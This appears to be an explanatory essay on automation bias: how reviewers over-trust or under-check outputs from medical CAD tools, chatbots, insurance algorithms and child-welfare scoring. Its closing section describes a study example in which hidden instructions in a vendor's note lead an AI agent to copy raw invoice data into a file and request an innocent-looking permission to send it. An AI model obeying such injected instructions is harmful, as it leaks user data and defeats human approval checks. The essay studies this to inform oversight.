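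But the tool may be much worse at detecting some cancers than others. If it marks only 30% of the cancers of one subtle type, it leaves 14 of the 20 cancers unmarked, along with the 56 harmless features. The chance that an unmarked feature is cancer is then 14 in 70, still 20%, so the missing mark is no evidence against cancer. A reader who trusts the missing mark as she would in ordinary cases will dismiss her own correct suspicion. To avoid this, she would have to know how reliable the tool is for this kind of case, which she cannot infer from its overall reliability.

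Even people who distrust a machine may follow its wrong advice. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence that readers relied on the tool more than usual for cancers that were hard to detect. Someone who is very uncertain and has no better source may turn to one she considers poor.

Readers can even miss cancers that the tool has marked. A tool that detects more cancers usually also marks more harmless areas, and readers spend time working out why each mark is there. If a correct mark is surrounded by obviously false ones, a reader may conclude that the tool has got the whole image wrong. She then trusts the tool too little, and a warning not to rely on it too much could make things worse.

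Experience does not fully protect people from following wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, warns that reliance on AI tools may encourage automation bias. Findings about gauges and alerts might not apply to chatbots, which answer almost any question in ordinary language. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments on reliance on AI, with 1,372 people in total. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny.

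Participants answered seven test questions of a type that has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with the AI assistant, a version of ChatGPT, could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

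The first experiment had 359 participants, 238 of whom could use the assistant. Those 238 consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The second figure overstates the assistant's influence, because people often give the tempting answer without any help. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the assistant answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it. If the wrong answers affected only the questions on which people consulted it, the overall drop of about 14 percentage points means a drop of about 27 points on those questions.

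Participants with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it. The assistant was wrong about half the time, but people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Participants received no feedback in this experiment, so they could discover an error only by working out the answer themselves.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time under time pressure and 74.6% without it. Time pressure made them worse at the questions in general, but it did not reliably change how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice.

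The third experiment tested whether pay and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned $0.20 for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. This is a large improvement, but the paid group still followed most of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave always gave the pay and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

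The accuracy figures make the improvement look less like immunity to bad advice:

| Share of correct answers | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Assistant available, its answer correct | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Assistant available, its answer wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With pay and feedback, people did better in all three conditions, including the one without the assistant. A wrong answer from the assistant lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the unpaid group and about 19 points in the paid one. Each person answered only one question without the assistant, so the comparison is too imprecise to show that incentives made the assistant's errors more harmful, but there is no sign that they made them less harmful. The paid participants may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they solved more of the puzzles themselves.

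Shaw and Nave distinguish automation bias, which they use to refer to particular errors, from cognitive surrender, a broader disposition in which people stop deliberating and take the AI system's judgement as their own. Their experiments do not establish this difference, because they recorded people's answers, their confidence and whether they consulted the assistant, but not how they reasoned. A participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would have produced the same data as one who copied the answer without thinking.

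The word "surrender" also makes the participants' behaviour sound more foolish than it was. People who use chatbots have probably found that they answer simple puzzles correctly, and the researchers had to instruct this one to be wrong. Even so, people with access to it did slightly better on average than those without (about 51% compared with 46%). Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system that performs better than the person using it can be reasonable, or even optimal. Like Skitka's students and the mammogram readers, the participants had the difficult task of recognising when a generally useful aid was wrong.

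### How text and code differ from an alarm

An alarm signals one thing, and the evidence for or against it is usually elsewhere. A pilot who receives a fire warning, for example, can check the engine temperature. A chatbot's answer comes with an explanation that serves as evidence for it, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments the wrong answers had explanations too. A reader who finds no flaw in the explanation may feel that she has checked the answer, but she has only examined more output from the same source. Asking the chatbot a follow-up question has the same limitation.

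The style of the text can also mislead. A person's clear and detailed explanation of a subject is some evidence that they understand it. A language model can write equally well whether it is right or wrong, so the reader loses a clue that works fairly well with people. Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be more likely when an answer is fluent and confident. But the assistant in their experiments always presented its wrong answers confidently, and they did not compare these with hesitant or clumsy ones, so the experiments do not show how much the style contributed.

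A long text also contains many claims, most of which may be correct. A reviewer who checks five statements in a report and finds them accurate has some evidence that the report is reliable, but she still doesn't know whether the sixth is true. She also has to decide what to check, whereas an operator with an alarm knows which gauge to look at. Omissions are harder to catch than errors. If the summary of a contract leaves out an important exception, nothing in the summary shows that it is missing, so the reviewer can notice only if she knows the contract or goes back to it.

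Unlike prose, code can be run. A failed test is as conspicuous as an alarm, however convincing the code looks. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. If the same AI system writes both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can affect both, and every test will pass. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty failed in a similar way because the two positions it compared came from the same instruments and therefore agreed.

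## When accepting costs less than checking

Running a test on a piece of code may take seconds, but tracing every claim in a long report to its source can take longer than writing the report. Even a reviewer who is alert, skilled and free to check everything may have good reason to accept some outputs without checking them. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort it takes and how much trouble it is likely to prevent, and the answer can differ for the reviewer and her employer.

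### What a check is worth

Suppose a reviewer can either accept an output or check it first. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss avoided by finding it, and c the cost of the check. A check saves L only when the output is wrong and the check finds the error, so on average it saves p × d × L. It pays when

p × d × L > c

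In an invented example, a machine drafts decisions on insurance claims and gets 1% of them wrong. A check takes three minutes and finds 60% of the errors. The insurer's staff spend 1,200 minutes correcting each error that gets through. A check therefore saves the insurer an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,200 = 7.2 minutes, more than twice the time it takes. But the reviewer spends only 60 of those 1,200 minutes herself, and colleagues in other departments spend the rest. Each three-minute check saves her an average of 0.36 minutes, or about 22 seconds.

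The reviewer therefore has reason to accept every draft without checking it, even though the insurer has reason to want them all checked. She may be better off accepting them even if she knows exactly how often the machine is wrong and is not lazy, tired or too trusting.

If the insurer buys a better machine that gets only 0.2% of the drafts wrong, a check is worth 1.44 minutes even to the insurer. That is less than the check takes, so both the insurer and the reviewer do better to accept drafts without checking. With these figures, checking is worthwhile for the insurer when the machine's error rate is above about 0.42%, and for the reviewer when it is above about 8.3%, so their interests conflict between those two rates.

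The rule applies to each output separately, so an average error rate can mislead. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drafts concern unusual claims, and the machine is wrong on 8% of those and 0.2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is just under 1%. Checking only the unusual claims takes a tenth of the time that checking everything would, and finds about 82% as many errors. A reviewer who checks one draft in ten may therefore be doing her job very well if she can tell which claims are unusual, but the mammogram readers had no easy way to tell which cases were.

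### Mistaken rejections

Checking can also do harm if the reviewer raises a false alarm and rejects a correct output. Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or an automatic device should detect failures. The better detector is the one with the better expected value, calculated from the probability of a failure, how often each detector misses failures and raises false alarms, and the benefits and harms of correct and incorrect decisions.

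If correct decisions cost nothing, the average cost of a detector is

q × m × M + (1 − q) × f × F

where q is the probability of a failure, m the share of failures that the detector misses, f the share of normal periods in which it raises a false alarm, and M and F the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Suppose, to invent another example, that a plant has a failure in one of every 1,000 periods. A device misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal periods. An operator misses 25% of failures but raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of normal periods. Over 1,000 periods, the device produces about 20 false alarms and the operator one. The device is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 127 times as much as a false alarm, even though it misses far fewer failures.

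By the same reasoning, mistaken rejections make the insurance reviewer's position worse. Suppose her checks lead her to reject 1% of the correct drafts, and each mistaken rejection gives her an extra hour of work. This adds about 0.6 minutes of work per check on average. The insurer still gains, since a check is worth 6.6 minutes to it after that deduction. But the reviewer's expected benefit was only 0.36 minutes, so she would lose by checking even if the check itself took no time. Real quotas and override rules can add to the burden of a rejection.

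The probability of a rare failure and the person's miss rate are both hard to estimate, which limits the accuracy of an expected-value analysis. Few organisations have seen enough rare failures to know how probable they are, and a person's miss rate can change when they use an aid. In Skitka's study, students with an aid missed far more of the events it did not announce than students without one. An engineer who measures how well people detect failures on their own, and uses that figure for people supervising a machine, will overestimate their performance.

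### What experience teaches a reviewer

In practice a reviewer does not know p and has to estimate it from her own experience. With the insurer's first machine, a check finds an error 0.6% of the time, or once in about 167 checks, so she spends some 500 minutes checking for each error she finds. Finding that error saves the insurer 1,200 minutes but saves the reviewer only 60, so the checking is worthwhile for the insurer but not for her. In the other 166 cases she learns only that she could have skipped the check.

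Even a conscientious reviewer who keeps records would be slow to learn whether checking is worthwhile. The chance of finding nothing in 167 checks, which take more than eight hours, is about 37% with the first machine and 82% with the better one. If she initially thinks she is equally likely to have either machine, and then finds nothing, she should still give a 31% chance to having the first, whose outputs are worth checking.

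She is even less likely to learn the size of the loss. The average loss of 1,200 minutes might come from 99 errors of about 200 minutes each and one of 100,000. At an error rate of 1%, an error that large occurs about once in 10,000 drafts. A reviewer who has seen only the smaller errors will estimate that a check is worth 1.2 minutes to the insurer and reasonably conclude from her evidence that the checking rule wastes time.

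Trust also changes with experience. John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) had people run a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice and repeatedly rate their trust in it. Trust fell when a fault occurred, then recovered gradually over later trials. If the insurance reviewer's trust follows the same pattern, it has plenty of time to recover, because at ten checks a day she finds an error about once in 17 working days. She may check more carefully after each error, but if the machine's errors are independent of each other, the next few drafts are no more likely to be wrong than any others, and her extra care may have faded by the time the next error occurs.

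In a further experiment with the simulated plant, Lee and Moray (1994) found that people's use of automatic control depended on how their trust in it compared with their confidence in their own manual control. Two people who trust a machine equally may therefore rely on it to different degrees. People who lose confidence in themselves can also come to rely on a machine more without trusting it more.

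How an assistant presents its help may also affect how much people rely on it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on AI assistance. People relied increasingly on systems designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, these people were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola thinks this decline is worst where questioning the system is more trouble than people expect verifying its output to be worth.

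That result does not fit a simple account in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A reviewer who did this afresh for each output should still catch an obvious error, because it takes little effort to find and check. But the reviewer has to look to notice even an obvious error, and someone who has found over many cases that looking isn't worth the effort may have stopped. The essay doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how far reliance went beyond what the system's record justified.

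Spatola also cites an analysis from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations do not automatically reduce over-reliance. They help mainly when working through the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided, and when users have a meaningful incentive to examine the output. In the decision rule's terms, people check more when c is low and their own L is high.

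### How a better machine can let through more errors

If reviewers check less as a machine improves, some of the improvement disappears. Let v be the share of outputs that a reviewer checks. She finds a share v × d of the errors, so the share of outputs that are wrong and still get through is

p × (1 − v × d)

The insurer's first machine makes errors in 1% of drafts, and 0.40% of drafts go out with an error even though the reviewer checks every one. Suppose the insurer replaces it with a machine that makes half as many errors, and the reviewer responds by checking only one draft in ten. Then 0.47% go out with an error. With these numbers, more errors get through than before whenever she checks less than a third of the drafts.

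The costs look different from the errors, however:

| Per 1,000 drafts | Errors made | Errors let through | Minutes spent checking | Total cost to the insurer, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine, all checked | 10 | 4.0 | 3,000 | 7,800 |
| Better machine, all checked | 5 | 2.0 | 3,000 | 5,400 |
| Better machine, a tenth checked | 5 | 4.7 | 300 | 5,940 |
| Better machine, none checked | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 6,000 |

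The total is the time spent checking plus 1,200 minutes for each error let through. The insurer would do best to keep checking everything, but it is still better off with the new machine and a careless reviewer than it was with the old machine and a careful one. It may look at this total and see no problem, but its customers would see one, because they receive more wrong decisions than before. Like the reviewer, an organisation can be content with a fall in checking that harms someone else.

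The table also assumes that checking the better machine's work still catches 60% of the errors. Since rare errors are harder to find, the benefit of checking everything would probably be smaller than the table shows.

### Whether rare checking is complacency

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missed failures alone do not show complacency. Someone monitoring several displays can look at only one at a time, so even if she divides her attention optimally, she will sometimes miss a brief fault on another display. She is complacent only if she looked less often than was optimal, and Moray and Inagaki objected that experimenters had inferred complacency without establishing the optimal rate.

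The objection applies to the 1993 experiment, in which people caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. The comparison shows that people could have watched the gauges more closely, but whether they should have depends on how much worse they would have done at steering and fuel management, and on how much each of those tasks mattered.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard. Its model of a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention among them. In the model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model indicated that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they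 became more efficient over time, which would be unexpected if growing complacency were causing their poor monitoring.

A best strategy that ignores reliability is compatible with the decision rule, under which a check is worth less when errors are rarer, because the two assume different goals for the operator. If she must catch every fault within ten seconds, she has to look at least every ten seconds, whether faults occur once an hour or once a year. If she may let some faults pass because looking takes effort, how often she should look depends heavily on how often faults occur. Both are sensible ways to define the best strategy, and the same behaviour could count as complacent under one and correct under the other.

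Researchers who defend the concept can reply that some tasks have a clearer standard. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could compare these with the readings participants called up. This method avoids judging people by the failures they missed. However, it measures only how completely they verified a diagnosis, not whether complete verification was worth the effort.

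Moray and Inagaki were right to ask for a standard, but any standard depends on whose losses it counts. The insurance reviewer who checks nothing behaves optimally if only her own 60 minutes count, and is complacent if the insurer's 1,200 count. The second standard is more useful for most purposes, because the insurer employs her to protect it from errors. Even by that standard she is not necessarily to blame. Her job requires more checking than it rewards, and a manager who wants to close that gap has to look at the rewards. In the Royal Majesty case the choice of standard makes little difference, since comparing two position readings took very little effort and the officers were aboard the ship they were putting at risk.

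### Making people answer for accuracy

If people skip checks because they bear little of the loss, they should check more when they have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* with 181 participants. People held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation-related errors. Accountability for speed did not have this effect.

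The decision rule offers a simple explanation. Having to answer for accuracy raises L, because an error has worse consequences for the person who lets it through, while having to answer for speed raises c, because each second spent on a check counts against them. An equally stern manager could therefore get more checking or none, depending on whether they ask about accuracy or speed.

In Mosier and colleagues' study of airline pilots, by contrast, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. The participants' situations may explain the difference. Professional pilots probably already feel responsible for an aircraft, even a simulated one, so an experimenter's demand adds little. Laboratory participants may have had hardly any stake in the outcome until the experimenter gave them one. In Skitka's earlier experiment with students, for example, a gauge in the red zone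 returned to a safe value after 10 seconds even if the student did nothing. The two studies also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

It is also unusually easy to hold people accountable in a laboratory, because the experimenter planted the errors and knows who missed them. An employer often does not find out. In the insurance example, a three-minute check is worthwhile for the reviewer only if she would lose at least 500 minutes for missing an error. If the insurer traces only one missed error in four back to the reviewer, the penalty for each one it traces has to be 2,000 minutes, which is more than the insurer loses from the error. Few employers could defend a penalty of that size. Such a penalty would also give reviewers a reason to keep checking after the machine had become so reliable that checking was no longer worthwhile.

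### How skill loss changes the calculation

So far, c and d have been constants, but a reviewer who rarely does the underlying work may take longer to check an output and be less likely to find its errors. Suppose that after some years the insurance reviewer needs six minutes for a check that used to take three, and finds 30% of the errors instead of 60%. If the machine is still wrong 1% of the time, a check now saves the insurer an average of 3.6 minutes but takes six, so accepting everything has become the right choice for the insurer too.

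No single decision to skip a check causes a reviewer's skill to decline, and each may have been correct when she made it. But the decision rule doesn't account for checking as practice. An organisation that applies the rule one output at a time will therefore tend to check too little, because it considers only the error a check might find today, not how the practice would help the reviewer find errors next year.

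The best-known recent evidence on skill loss among users of AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI tools that mark suspicious areas on the screen raised this rate by about 8 percentage points. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who have become used to such a tool perform without it.

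Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower.

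This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Workload is one possible cause, since busier doctors may find less. The study included 1,382 colonoscopies performed after AI was introduced, with or without its help, which was 74% more than before. That count excludes the first 100 at each centre. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds trends over time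 and seasonal variation as possible causes. It found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI only in this study, and treats that evidence as an early signal.

The drop may also matter less to patients than it first appears. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination before and after the introduction (0.062 and 0.063). They found cancer in six patients before it and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that any additional growths the doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

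A newer study did not find a loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The rates for the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for the seven inexperienced ones. After adjustment for differences between the patients, neither group's rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first.

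The Norwegian study was prospective and much larger, so it deserves more weight as a test of whether experienced doctors lose the ability to find sizeable polyps. But it does not refute the Polish study. It did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected a decline limited to small growths. The tool also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. In Poland, the tool was on for some days and off for others. A doctor who is used to seeing suspicious areas marked may search less actively on a day without marks. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of skill, and quicker to reverse. It would also help explain how doctors with decades of experience could get worse within three months.

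Neither study directly measured d in the decision rule. Both tested doctors working without AI, whereas a reviewer has to find errors in a machine's work. A doctor could still be able to spot polyps unaided but fail to notice the ones the tool leaves unmarked.

People who learn a job with the machine from the start have no earlier skill to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with an AI tool did better in their later colonoscopies than those with conventional training. The study retrospectively compared only six doctors, so this is weak evidence. The result is still plausible, because a tool that points out a polyp the trainee has missed gives her immediate feedback on her search. A reviewer who receives a finished answer before trying the problem gets no such feedback,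 and may never learn how to check the answer.

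## How work rules penalise disagreement with the machine

A reviewer who finds an error still has to reject the machine's output, and many workplaces make that harder than accepting it. Accepting may take one click, while rejecting requires a written reason, a supervisor's approval or an argument with a manager. Under the decision rule, these obstacles reduce what she gains by finding an error, so she has less reason to look for one. If she will accept the output whatever she finds, she gains nothing by checking it, even when checking takes no effort.

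### A target for matching the algorithm

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages the care of older patients who need rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million earlier ones and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. A case manager runs the algorithm, follows the patient's recovery, then either asks for more days or recommends that the insurer stop paying. One of the company's doctors makes the final decision.

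Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set case managers a target for how closely their patients' stays should match the predictions. The total days their patients stayed had to be within 3% of the predicted total in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023. If the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, the 2023 target meant their stays could add up to no more than 101.

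If a case manager has 27 patients, as one did when the reporters watched, and the algorithm predicts 17 days for each, the limit allows 4.6 extra days in total. A nursing-home association told a Senate investigation about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who was due to receive intravenous medicine for another 16 days after that. One extension of that length would be more than three times the case manager's whole allowance. The case manager could still meet the target if other patients left early, because the 2023 figure included patients who soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. But the calculation did not consider whether the 16 days were medically necessary.

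Such a target is easier to defend for a large population, where patients who need more time should balance those who need less if the predictions are right on average. Chance matters too much for one case manager. Suppose actual stays vary around correct predictions with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who did everything right would still exceed the 1% limit about 46% of the time with 27 patients, and about 36% of the time with 300. The surest way to stay under the limit would be to send patients home early.

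UnitedHealth told the reporters that naviHealth did not give employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. It said that doctors made adverse decisions according to Medicare's coverage rules. A spokesperson added that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it. However, one of the documents lists the target among an individual case manager's goals.

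The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence about what happened to people who missed it is weaker, because it comes from three former case managers, two of them anonymous. The third, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing her performance goals, including this one, but also for filing paperwork late.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. A judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that the company broke contracts that said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes these decisions, and the court left that question for later. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how its care coordinators are evaluated, paid and disciplined, which should show more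 clearly how managers used the target. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until December 31, 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

### Who has to justify a disagreement

Nursing homes often objected when naviHealth wanted to discharge a patient. If a nurse said that a patient was not safe to leave, case managers were to follow a training document and explain that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people around the country, then ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the document was meant to elicit evidence from nursing homes. The question is fair if the person asking it can act on the answer, but asking it means assuming the prediction is correct until the people who have examined the patient prove otherwise.

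Inside the company, too, case managers had more to explain when they disagreed with the prediction than when they went along with it. According to former employees, managers pushed back when staff tried to extend care beyond the predicted date, and questioned whether staff who kept doing so needed retraining. Lynch told angry relatives that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision.

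Case managers also took some risk when they followed a wrong prediction. If a patient appealed, the stay usually lasted several days longer, and supervisors wanted to know why the patient had not been ready to go home. But this happened only if someone appealed, while a successful request for more days always added to the case manager's total.

These accounts suggest that staff had more to fear from overriding the algorithm than from accepting its errors, but they do not measure how managers assign blame. That would require comparing how managers react to a mistaken override and to an equally serious error that staff accepted, which is hard when most accepted errors are never discovered.

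### When accepting takes about a second

Reviewers may accept outputs because they have no time to check them. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in 2023 on PxDx, a system that let doctors at the US insurer Cigna reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, the doctors used it to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

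A former Cigna doctor, quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, said it took 10 seconds to deny 50 claims at a time. The 1.2 seconds per case is therefore an average over batches, not the length of a quick look at each one. At that rate, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. A doctor who wanted to disagree with the system would have had to open a file, and could not have opened many without falling far behind this pace.

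Cigna told ProPublica, which published the investigation, that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". Cigna said it built the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. The dispute has since moved to a federal court in California. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on October 30, 2026 to represent a class of 3 million members.

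The timing shows that the doctors did not review individual files, but not that the denials were wrong. A claim may fail a simple rule about diagnosis codes for good reason, in which case reading the file would not change the decision. The objection is that US insurance laws and regulations require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds, and clicking on a batch of 50 adds no medical judgement to the software's result.

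At naviHealth, the pressure came from the number of patients. The case manager with 27 patients had recently handled 40 in one week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. When staff complained that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor told them the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read all the documents in a case.

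American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey that asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives with 27%. The survey measured opinions, and respondents had to choose between these two answers even though they may describe the same problem. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, the company that ran the survey, said that people with an incentive to speed through a process will probably defer to the AI.

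Patrick Hall of George Washington University points out in the same article that organisations can also hide how long checking takes. If an AI system prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them, the company may prefer to report only the three minutes. A manager who sees that figure will think the reviewer is the slow part.

### What a low override rate shows

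A low override rate can mean that reviewers are careless or that the machine is good, so the rate alone is a poor way to judge reviewers. Suppose one machine is wrong in 2% of cases and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors. Another is wrong in 20% of cases and its reviewers catch 9%. If neither group rejects any correct outputs, both override the machine in 1.8% of cases. But in every 1,000 cases, the first group misses two errors and the second misses 182.

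A high override rate is equally ambiguous, because the reviewers may be rejecting correct outputs. A change in the rate is also hard to interpret by itself. If reviewers override less after a software update, the machine may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking the outputs. To tell which, an organisation has to know how many of the accepted outputs were wrong, and it cannot learn this from the reviewers' decisions.

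Penalties make the rate even harder to interpret, because staff can examine a case carefully, conclude that the machine is wrong and still accept its output. At naviHealth, a case manager who thought a patient needed more time might not ask for it, so a count of requests would miss some of the disagreement.

People can also misread appeals, which seem to offer an independent measure of an algorithm's errors. Many posts about the UnitedHealth lawsuit say that the company's algorithm has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that this figure comes from the families' complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would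 have re-examined the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be far below 90%, but 180 known errors would give little reason to think that the remaining denials were correct.

### Frequent overrides in child-welfare screening

People sometimes disagree with a machine even when they need approval to do so. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, meaning send someone to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a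 supervisor's approval not to investigate.

Despite the name, the workers investigated only 66% of these cases, rejecting about a third of the tool's strongest recommendations. Their decisions still shifted towards its recommendations. Among cases that met the threshold when the researchers recalculated the scores, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

Because of a technical fault, some data reached the tool incorrectly, often as zeros, and it displayed scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been, which let them check whether workers had overridden the tool when it was wrong. Workers investigated 57% of the cases the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. They were more likely to override wrong labels, but they still followed most of them.

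They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations suggest that this was good judgement. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and for 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

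The researchers call a score wrong when it differs from what the same model would have produced with correct data. The corrected score can also be wrong about a child, and a case that scored 18 but should have scored 17 may still need investigating. Some workers who followed a wrong score therefore made a reasonable decision.

The workers had several advantages over the people in the insurance cases. They heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so a fault in the tool's data did not affect everything they saw. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The county also did not expect them to follow the score in every case, so they were free to disagree with it in practice as well as on paper. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these conditions mattered most, and they wondered whether workers hired after the tool was introduced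 would do as well.

The supervisor's role may also have differed from that of a naviHealth manager. Asking for approval takes effort, which should discourage overrides. But a worker who decides not to investigate a high-risk family takes on a frightening responsibility, and a supervisor who approves the decision shares it. An approval rule might therefore make some people more willing to override, provided supervisors judge the case and not the number of requests. The study cannot show this, because it did not compare these cases with similar ones in which workers could reject a mandatory label on their own.

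### Permission prompts for AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, for example by editing files or sending messages. Many ask the user for permission before they do something consequential. Approving a request lets the work continue, while refusing interrupts the task and leaves the user to work out what the agent should do instead. Users who have to approve many requests may check them less and less carefully, a pattern called approval fatigue.

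An approval rate, like an override rate, does not show how closely people look. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, a user with perfect judgement approves 99.9% of requests and a user who never reads them approves 100%. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were unsafe.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each decide whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a careful person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

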